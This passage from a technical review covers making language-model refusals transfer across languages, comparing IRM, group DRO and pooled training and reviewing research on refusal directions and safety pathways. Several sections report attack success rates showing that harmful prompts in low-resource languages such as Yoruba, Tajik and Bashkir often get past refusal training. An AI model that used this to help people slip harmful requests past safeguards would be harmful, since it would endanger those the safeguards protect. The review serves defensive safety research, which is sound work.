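Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, accept much of this criticism and try to fix IRMv1. They prove that the penalty in each environment is at most a constant times the total training loss. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore incurs almost no penalty, whatever features it uses. This matters for refusal because a language model can probably fit a few thousand refusals very closely.

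Their repair squares each example's gradient before averaging, so positive and negative gradients no longer cancel. One version, v-IRMv1, also penalizes the variance of this average across environments, as V-REx does with the loss. Another, mm-IRMv1, concentrates on the environment where it is largest. Unlike the original penalty, the new one is positive even for the correct invariant rule when the labels are noisy, so a low value does not show that a rule is invariant.

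They tested the methods on four image datasets. Two are artificial, one of coloured digits and one of coloured pictures of clothing. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The figures are percentages of correct answers in the test environments.

| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured clothing | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
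| Pooled training | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 | 69.3 |

Nearly all of the repaired penalty's large average advantage over pooled training comes from the two artificial datasets. On PACS and VLCS, the two methods score within a point of each other.

Invariance methods depend on differences between training environments. When Yoshida and Slavakis made two environments more alike in a test on simple linear data, IRMv1's error in weighting the invariant features rose from 0.49 to 1.42, and the error of mm-IRMv1, a repaired version, rose from 0.22 to 1.01. The repair reduced the error, but neither method worked well when the environments were nearly the same.

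### DomainBed and the choice of settings

The best-known experimental challenge to IRM came from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They suspected that published methods looked good partly because researchers had compared them with carelessly tuned pooled training. Their test suite, DomainBed, compared nine methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the one held out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings per method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

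Researchers normally choose settings such as the learning rate and, for IRM, the penalty weight λ by testing each trained model on held-out data that resembles the final test data. In domain generalization no such data should be available, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose settings. The first uses held-out data from the training environments. The second holds out each training environment in turn, trains on the rest and averages the results. The third, which they call an oracle, uses data from the test environment, and they do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

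| Data for choosing settings | Pooled, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Pooled, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's average is higher than pooled training's only under the oracle rule, which uses test results to choose the settings, and that lead comes from the coloured digits. Without them, pooled training would be 1.8 points ahead. No method beat pooled training's average by more than one point under any of the three rules for choosing settings. The large gain on coloured digits in the original IRM paper nearly disappears when researchers choose the settings without looking at test results.

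A developer working on refusal would face the same difficulty. If the developer tries 20 values of λ and keeps the one with the fewest errors on spare English and French prompts, a value near zero may win, because spurious cues work well in those languages. If the developer instead picks the value that works best in Latvian, Latvian is no longer an unseen language. Holding out each training language in turn avoids both problems, but it assumes that new languages will resemble the training ones, and it takes 240 training runs with twelve languages and 20 values. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

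DomainBed does not show that pooled training generalizes well. On the wildlife-camera pictures, pooled training was only 47.2% accurate with settings chosen on the training environments. DomainBed also expresses doubt that some of the datasets are realistic, and does not rule out that a method could beat pooled training. The experiments used image classifiers from 2020, which are very different from current language models.

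### Pooled training since DomainBed

Later work has mostly strengthened the critics' case. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies that found pooled training hard to beat and calls its success a persistent puzzle. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the DomainBed result led the field to focus on rigorous evaluation.

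The pooled-training baseline has also improved. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) kept the pooled objective but started from better pretrained models, trained until performance stopped improving, retrained with the spare data included, and averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. Average accuracy on five of the DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9% with the type of network that DomainBed had used, and from 61.1% to 78.6% with a newer type. Their main comparison does not include IRM, so the results do not show how IRM would do with the same improvements.

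Much of the second gain came from pretraining. With the newer network, the average was 65.3% after pretraining on about 1.4 million labelled images and 78.6% after pretraining on 142 million selected images. Teterwak and colleagues also searched a large public collection of web images, of the kind used for pretraining, and found near-copies of 7.5% to 9% of the images they sampled from three of the five datasets. The supposedly new environments were therefore not entirely new to models pretrained on such images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also finds the standard benchmarks too easy for large pretrained models and suggests contaminated pretraining data as a possible reason.

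These results complicate the comparison between IRM and pooled training because, if a model has already learned from similar data in pretraining, the fine-tuning objective may matter less than whether fine-tuning preserves what it learned. Teterwak and colleagues took several steps to preserve it, such as training the new output layer first while keeping the rest of the network fixed. A refusal study comparing IRM with pooled training would need to use the same pretrained model for both methods and tune them equally carefully.

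### IRM on shortcuts in text

Most of the experiments above used images, but the strongest recent evidence for IRM comes from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They added a misleading cue to each dataset in three ways, which made nine set-ups. In one, they inserted words that matched the correct label 70% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and never in the test environment.

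IRM was more accurate than pooled training in the test environment in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with inserted words, pooled training was right 11.7% of the time and IRM 67.2%. IRM was less accurate in the training environments, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The theory of invariance predicts this pattern. IRM's advantage tended to grow as the cue's strength differed more between the two environments, and when the strength was the same in both, IRM had no difference to learn from.

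The researchers then tested a naturally occurring cue, gender. They trained classifiers to decide from a short biography which of two professions a person had, such as physician or nurse. They selected the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and reversed this link in the test data. Average test accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.35% with pooled training and 78.78% with IRM. IRM helped more when the two professions were similar, because classifiers trained on pooled data then relied more on gender.

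Alarming words are harder to deal with than inserted ones because they have their own meaning and often do bear on whether a request is harmful. In the study's closest comparison, the researchers added one actor's name mostly to positive film reviews and another's mostly to negative ones. IRM with a moderate penalty classified 74.5% of the test reviews correctly, against 73.9% for pooled training. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but accuracy fell to 70.4%. A refusal model that learned to disregard alarming words could similarly lose some useful information.

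These results are consistent with the critics' theorems. Each set-up has one main cue and two training environments, which is fairly close to the conditions under which Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM works. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the pretrained language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. Developers who teach a model to refuse usually train the model itself, which creates more ways to keep the IRM penalty low without the model becoming invariant.

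The other difference is that the researchers chose how much the cue would vary. Dranker and colleagues had tested IRM on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that they found little improvement over pooled training under realistic conditions. Grunenwald and colleagues add that IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and did better when Dranker's team had built them to differ in a known bias. Languages are closer to genres, since a developer does not control how strongly an alarming word signals harm in Polish or Latvian. Unless the strength of that signal happens to vary enough between languages, the critics would expect well-tuned pooled training on the same prompts to protect an unseen language about as well as IRM.

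## The case for optimizing the worst-served language

Pooled training can produce a good average while leaving one language poorly protected. Supporters of group DRO would instead train on whichever language currently has the highest loss, whether or not the model learns an invariant rule.

### How the weights move

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted the method to large neural networks. With languages as the groups, the objective is

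$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{e}\ R_e(\theta)$$

where *R*ₑ is again the average loss in language *e*. Unlike V-REx, this objective depends only on the highest loss. Jumping to the worst language at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each language a weight *q*ₑ and solve an equivalent problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{e} q_e R_e(\theta)$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The two problems have the same solution because a weighted average is highest when the worst-served language has all the weight.

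Training alternates between two steps. The first raises the weights of languages with high losses:

$$q_e \leftarrow \frac{q_e\,e^{\eta R_e}}{\sum_{j} q_j\,e^{\eta R_j}}$$

Here η sets how quickly the weights respond, and the sum runs over all training languages *j*. The second step changes the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss. In practice, each update uses a small sample of the data, and the method takes about as long as ordinary training.

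The table below shows three updates with invented losses. All three languages start with a weight of 0.333. η is 1, far higher than in real training, to make the changes visible.

| Update | English loss | Polish loss | Latvian loss | English weight | Polish weight | Latvian weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.219 | 0.295 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.168 | 0.276 | 0.556 |
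| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.143 | 0.304 | 0.553 |

By the third update, Polish has the highest loss, so its weight rises and Latvian's stops growing. Latvian still has the largest weight because the weights reflect all the losses so far. The highest loss has fallen from 1.00 to 0.60, while the English loss has risen from 0.20 to 0.35.

### Why large networks need regularization

Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which weakens group DRO as well as the IRMv1 penalty. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing left to correct, even if the model still fails on new examples from one group.

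Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three tasks, each with a misleading cue. In one, a model told waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds in the training pictures appeared against water. In another, it judged hair colour in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people were men. In the third, it decided how two sentences were related when words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction. Each combination of label and cue formed a group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples from the worst group.

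| Task | Pooled, full training | Group DRO, full training | Pooled, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Stopping training early is a form of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. When both methods were stopped early, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of pooled training. A strong penalty on large parameter values also worked for the two image tasks, but not for the sentence pairs.

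Group DRO for refusal would probably need similar care. Small groups are the easiest to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding *C*/√*n*ₑ to each group's loss, where *n*ₑ is the number of examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird images from 84.6% to 90.5%. The same adjustment could help when a low-resource language has few training prompts.

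### What the guarantee covers

If *p*ₑ is the share of users' prompts in language *e*, then for any mixture of the training languages

$$\sum_e p_e R_e(\theta)\ \le\ \max_e R_e(\theta)$$

The average loss across the training languages cannot exceed the loss on the worst-served one, however traffic divides between them. Lowering the worst loss therefore lowers the limit on the average. This limit holds for new prompts only if the training losses carry over to them, which is why regularization matters.

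The guarantee does not cover Swahili, because Swahili is not a mixture of English, Polish and Latvian. It also does not cover prompts that switch language mid-sentence, unless the training data contains them. Even for a training language, the guarantee depends on the distribution of prompts staying the same, as Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *TPO*, so it could fail in Polish if people found new ways to phrase harmful requests.

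Arjovsky and colleagues proved a further limit when they made the case for IRM. Under certain technical conditions, the model with the lowest worst-case loss is also a stationary point of

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(\theta)$$

for some non-negative weights λₑ. At a stationary point the slope of the loss is zero, so pooled training with those weights could stop at the same model. If every reweighting of the training languages favours a spurious cue, group DRO will use the cue too.

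This happens in the earlier invented example, where the alarming word is a better signal than the content in both training languages, and so in any mixture of them. Group DRO here amounts to training only on the second language, the one with the higher loss. The resulting model has a slightly lower loss in that language than the pooled model (0.264 against 0.269), but its decisions still follow the word. It therefore makes as many errors as the pooled model in the unseen language, although its loss there is lower (0.834 against 0.985).

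Group DRO would find the invariant rule if the developer grouped prompts differently, putting those where the word points to the right response in one group and those where it misleads in another. The loss would then be 0.375 in both groups. Sagawa and colleagues used groups of this kind, but they knew in advance which cue to worry about. A developer with twelve languages could more easily separate harmful from harmless prompts in each language, making 24 groups. Over-refusal in one language could then also count as the worst case.

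Despite the result about stationary points, group DRO can achieve a lower worst-case loss than any fixed reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues construct a small problem in which the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed set of weights leads to 1.0. This can happen because neural network losses are not convex, so they may have several separate low points. In their sentence-pair experiment, accuracy in the worst group was 64.8% when all groups had equal weight and 77.7% with group DRO. These gains are within the training groups, though, and do not show that the model has learned a rule that holds outside them.

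### Translation and speech

Researchers have tested group DRO with languages as groups in machine translation and speech recognition. Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained small translation models on two sets of eight languages and one set of four, each paired with English. They found plain group DRO too cautious. Between a model with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 in three languages and a model with losses of 1.0 in all three, group DRO selects the second, although most developers would choose the first.

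Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on German, French, Tamil and Turkish using BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). For translation into English, plain group DRO averaged 23.38, against 24.76 for pooled training that sampled languages with less data more often. It also did worse on Tamil, the lowest-scoring language, at 15.78 against 16.31. A modified method that kept the weights closer to each language's share of the data reached 25.06 on average and 16.48 on Tamil. They also subtracted from each language's loss the loss that pooled training had already achieved, so that a naturally hard language would not dominate training. In another of their language sets, Korean had the most data but kept a high loss, so the amount of data is a poor guide to which language needs more weight.

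The most thorough test is in speech recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models on five sets of six languages, with one hour of recordings per language. It repeated the experiment on two of the sets with more data where it was available, for 14 comparisons in all. Plain group DRO raised the average error in all 14 and the worst language's error in seven.

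The trouble came from the CTC loss function, which tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though the models recognized it well. Some languages also have a higher minimum loss that training cannot reduce. Over time, group DRO can shift nearly all the weight to such a language.

CTC-DRO makes two changes. It compares batches of recordings with about the same total duration, and it replaces the loss in the weight update with

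$$\frac{R_e}{q_e+\alpha}$$

where α is a positive constant. A language that already has a large weight then gains less from the same loss. If α is 0.5, for example, a language with weight 0.1 gets 1.8 times the boost of a language with weight 0.6. The table shows the percentage of wrong characters in the worst language of each set for one of the models, called MMS, with equal data per language.

| Language set | Pooled training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
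|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 |

CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 comparisons, and the lowest average error in 13. The largest improvement was in Cantonese, where error fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. In another test with 18 languages and equal data, the worst-language error fell by about 9% relative to pooled training.

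More languages also make the weights harder to learn. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) gives an algorithm for convex problems that needs at most about four times as many steps when the number of groups quadruples. The earlier guarantee for group DRO required at least 16 times as many. The paper also suggests averaging the losses of several of the worst groups, so that one outlier cannot dominate.

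All the test languages in these translation and speech experiments were also training languages. In *Domain Generalization for Language-Independent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Gao, Ni and colleagues (2022) tested both IRM and DRO on the harder task of transcribing speech sounds in languages absent from training. Bartelds and colleagues report that the results for DRO were negative. This suggests that group DRO may not protect an unseen language, although recognizing unfamiliar sounds may be quite unlike recognizing a harmful request.

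### Whether refusal losses are comparable

Group DRO could fail for refusal in the same way as for speech. Language models process text in fragments, and the same sentence often takes more fragments in a low-resource language than in English. Suppose a refusal has 20 fragments in English and 60 in Bengali, and the SFT loss is 0.1 per fragment in both. The total loss is then 2 in English and 6 in Bengali, even though the model predicts each fragment equally well. Averaging the loss over fragments removes this difference, but not differences caused by bad translations or by fragments being easier to predict in one language than another.

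With DPO, group DRO can't be used to identify the worst-served language at the start of training. The model is then identical to its frozen copy, so the loss on every pair of answers is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the language. A model that refuses nearly everything in English and almost nothing in Bengali starts with the same DPO loss in both. Later, the losses depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point, and longer answers can produce larger changes.

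Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, offer a better measure. For each prompt they take the average log-probability per fragment of a safe answer and subtract that of an unsafe one. They average over length because unsafe answers are often longer than refusals. Using 100 prompts per language, they compared this gap with the ASR in six languages. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

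| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ASR | 9% | 15% | 22% | 50% | 57% | 55% |

The order is almost exactly as hoped. The size of the gap is less informative, since Chinese and Korean have similar gaps but very different ASRs. For Qwen2.5, another model in the study, Swahili had a slightly larger gap than Bengali (0.20 against 0.14) but a much higher ASR (98% against 69%).

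A developer could base the weights on this gap, or on ASRs measured during training, since the weight update needs only one number per language. Measuring ASRs would require repeatedly generating and grading answers in every language, and graders are less reliable in some languages. Both approaches would lose the mathematical guarantee, because it applies to the training loss.

### Group DRO with preference data

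Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group objective to DPO and a related method, IPO. They trained Google's Gemma-2B model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country as a group. The group version of IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst group than ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues mention helpful and harmful data as a possible use but do not test it. They also say the method offers no significant advantage when the groups have equal data and are about equally difficult. RefusEU has similar numbers of prompts in all 12 languages, so any benefit would have to come from differences in difficulty.

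The gains may be small. Jian and Yang tested a similar group-only method on six groups of text about emotions, changing the groups' proportions between training and testing. Compared with DPO, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 76.15% to 76.76% for a small Qwen model and lowered it from 83.44% to 83.39% for a small Llama model. Training the Qwen model on slightly altered internal representations of the prompts helped more, raising worst-group accuracy to 80.43%. Neither Jian and Yang nor Ramesh and colleagues used refusal data.

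Other robust methods consider changes to the whole distribution of prompts instead of the proportions of named groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) includes a version of DPO that minimizes the worst loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. It uses total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the training data contains no Swahili prompts, a distribution of Swahili prompts is at distance 1 from it. A smaller limit excludes that distribution, while a limit of 1 allows every distribution, which is too broad to be useful. To cover an unseen language, a robust method needs a measure of distance that places a Swahili request near its English translation.

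## The case that transfer comes from representations shared since pretraining

The rival explanation is that pretraining largely determines how well refusal transfers between languages, whether safety training uses IRM, pooled training or group DRO. A model pretrained on text in many languages tends to represent a sentence and its translation similarly. If English safety training teaches the model to refuse whenever its internal representation of a request indicates harm, it should also refuse a Swahili request with a similar representation, even if the safety data contained no Swahili. In a language the model barely knows, the representation may be too different for refusal to transfer.

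If this explanation is right, refusal in an unseen language should depend much more on how well the model represents prompts in that language than on which languages were used in safety training. More Swahili text in pretraining should improve refusal in Swahili, while adding German and Korean refusals to the safety data should help little.

### The geometry of refusal

Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers, so each prompt corresponds to a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. The refusal direction for language *e* runs from the average point for harmless prompts to the average point for harmful ones:

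$$r_e=\mathbb{E}_e[h(x)\mid\text{harmful}]-\mathbb{E}_e[h(x)\mid\text{harmless}]$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations at the end of prompt *x*. The cosine similarity of two languages' directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. A prompt's harm score is its position along the direction. In the simplest picture, the model refuses when the score passes a threshold.

Parallel directions do not guarantee equal safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful prompts score 10 on average in English and harmless ones 2, while the Swahili averages are 5 and 1, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the model refuses prompts that score above 6, it refuses 98% of harmful prompts in English but only 31% in Swahili. Yet a random harmful prompt in Swahili still scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time.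 Lowering the Swahili threshold to 3 would raise refusal of harmful prompts to 84%, but the model would also refuse 16% of harmless ones. Refusal can therefore fail in a language because the direction differs, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, or because the threshold is wrong.

### Parallel directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages and computed a refusal direction in each from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The directions were roughly parallel across languages in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion). Interventions on these directions provided evidence that they help cause refusal, including when a direction from one language is applied in another.

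The languages differed more in how well the models separated harmful from harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette score. If *a* is a prompt's average distance from prompts of its own kind and *b* is its average distance from prompts of the other kind, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. An average score near 1 means the two kinds form tight, distant clusters, and one near 0 means the clusters overlap. The table compares this score with the compliance rate, the share of 572 harmful test prompts that the model did not refuse.

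| Language | Llama: separation | Llama: compliance | Gemma: separation | Gemma: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models answer harmful prompts outside English because harmful and harmless prompts are weakly separated. Two results fit this explanation: the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two clusters, and in Gemma, compliance rises as separation falls. But in Llama, Yoruba has better separation than German and a compliance rate more than 20 times as high. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still too close to the harmless one. A shifted threshold would also produce this result, since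 the silhouette score doesn't depend on where the threshold lies.

The researchers' choice of prompts also limits the finding about parallel directions. Before computing each direction, they discarded harmful prompts for which the model's first word was unlikely to begin a refusal. The directions therefore show that refusals in Korean resemble refusals in English, but they provide less evidence about the harmful Korean prompts that the model answers.

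### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, and Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with very little data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure with three more languages on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Language | Separation | Compliance |
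|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and influenced refusal in most of the other languages tested, though only weakly in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably influence refusal in any language, including their own. The model refused few prompts in either language, perhaps too few to give a clean direction.

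The English direction substantially affected refusal in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01) at the layer Ivanova used for English. The two directions were more alike at later layers, around 35 to 40 instead of 30, and the Tajik direction was most like the English one at earlier layers, around 20 to 25. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that the model represents at other layers.

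Similarity to a better-known language may help only when the two languages are also written similarly. Belarusian is close to Russian and uses the same alphabet, apart from a few letters. Tajik is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic rather than Arabic script, and the model refused only 8% of harmful prompts in it. This is a guess from two languages, and the study did not test Russian or Persian.

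The study covers only one model. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. The compliance rate also overstates the danger because it counts every answer that is not a refusal. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was about 24%, but the attack success rate was only 16%.

### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, dispute the idea of a universal representation of harm. They studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, with native speakers correcting machine translations of harmful prompts and writing localized versions. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction each language retained:

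$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{e}}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%$$

The result is 100% if language *e* has exactly the English direction, zero if the two are perpendicular, and negative if they point in broadly opposite ways. It also falls if the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is smaller than in English. These are the percentages for the literal translations, at layer 16:

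| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Half the figures are negative, and only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. Its cosine similarity with English was 0.46. Native speakers who read the answers found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages, as expected under the shared-representation view. The literal and localized directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.95, so localized wording made little difference to the geometry.

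The results of Oppong and colleagues differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because of the data. Wang and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from different datasets, such as a collection of translated sentences for Twi and a set of safety prompts for English. Each direction therefore also reflects the difference between two kinds of text, which could turn it away from the English direction even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. The translations in PolyRefuse, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, share topics and phrasing, which may account for some of the parallelism.

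Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They also warn that the models split some of these languages, especially Amharic, into so many word fragments that the measurements may be distorted. It is also hard to tell from the answers whether a model understood a request. For example, the paper presents one Swahili answer from Mistral as understanding a harmful request and complying, but the note beside it records only limited understanding.

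### A signal of harm without a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues for a more optimistic version of the shared-representation view. Across 23 languages and three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, as in the invented Swahili example, so they exceeded the threshold less often.

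One or two examples each of harmful and harmless prompts from the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. With 32 of each, the researchers built a classifier that strengthened the signal when it classified a prompt as harmful. In six low-resource languages, this method raised refusal of harmful prompts to 67.2% on average, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports that 93.7% of the remaining failures in Gemma were prompts that the classifier had wrongly classified as harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that it had correctly classified as harmful but that the model still did not refuse, so a better threshold could not have fixed them.

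Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that the original test was too easy. Its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones, so a classifier could tell them apart by surface features. Balani and Panda trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless prompts and then with XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

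| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than chance on the harder test. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed a similar pattern. If the signal is this weak, moving the threshold cannot make a model refuse harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones that resemble them.

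Balani and Panda tried to rule out poor translation as the cause. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts translated back into English about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Long sequences of word fragments may explain part of the fall. Qwen used 8.19 fragments in Telugu for each English word, compared with 1.07 in Mandarin. Hindi is an exception, with 5.34 fragments per English word but only a small fall in AUC.

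The translation check can miss errors in XSTest prompts. Some of these prompts rely on English double meanings, such as "killing" a computer process, and a literal translation can lose the harmless meaning but still translate back into the original English. The harmful prompts also changed between the two tests, so the look-alike harmless prompts may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a high AUC on ordinary harmless prompts is weak evidence that a model represents harm in a new language.

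### Shared safety pathways

A direction describes all of a layer's activations together. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the individual parts of a model that produce refusals. They studied Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 in English and nine other languages. For each language, they used 802 unsafe prompts paired with refusals and 1,000 harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers.

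They scored every neuron by its contribution to the answer. In each layer, they took the top 3% for refusals and removed any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on unsafe prompts, or if a change in one altered the other, and called the linked neurons a safety pathway. Languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English one had lower ASRs before any extra training.

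Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters attached to the English pathway, less than 1% of each model. They used harmful prompts with safe answers, in English and in translation. To test an unseen language, they left its data out and trained Gemma on the rest. The table shows the ASR on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Language left out | AdvBench-x, before | AdvBench-x, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
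|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.81% | 1.35% | 13.02% | 7.30% |
| Korean | 4.81% | 0.58% | 10.16% | 1.90% |
| Afrikaans | 2.69% | 0.19% | 4.44% | 2.86% |
| Hungarian | 2.12% | 0.58% | 9.21% | 4.44% |
| Nepali | 3.85% | 0.58% | 13.65% | 2.86% |

The attack success rate fell in every language left out of refusal training, which shows that the training's effect can carry over between languages. This doesn't show that the shared pathways are responsible, because the researchers did not test ordinary fine-tuning with the same languages left out. They also kept the best-performing version of the model from each training run. If they chose it by its performance in the left-out languages, those languages were not fully unseen.

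Miao and colleagues trained on all the languages together and compared their pathways with random ones of equal size. In Gemma, their pathways lowered the average ASR on AdvBench-x from 7.77% to 0.24%, while the random ones lowered it only to 3.73%. In Llama, the average fell from 20.86% to 0.88% with their pathways and to 1.60% with the random ones, so most of the improvement on AdvBench-x evidently did not depend on finding the right neurons.

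English-only training should do nearly as well as multilingual training if pretraining has already connected the languages. For Gemma, English-only training lowered the average ASR on MultiJail from 12.32% to 3.87%, and adding the other languages lowered it to 2.29%, so most of the gain came from English alone. Qwen3 needed data in other languages, since its ASR was 23.39% after English-only training and 8.29% after multilingual training. It is unclear whether English-only training helped Qwen3 at all, because the paper's tables give its starting ASR as 15.17% in one place and 28.11% in another.

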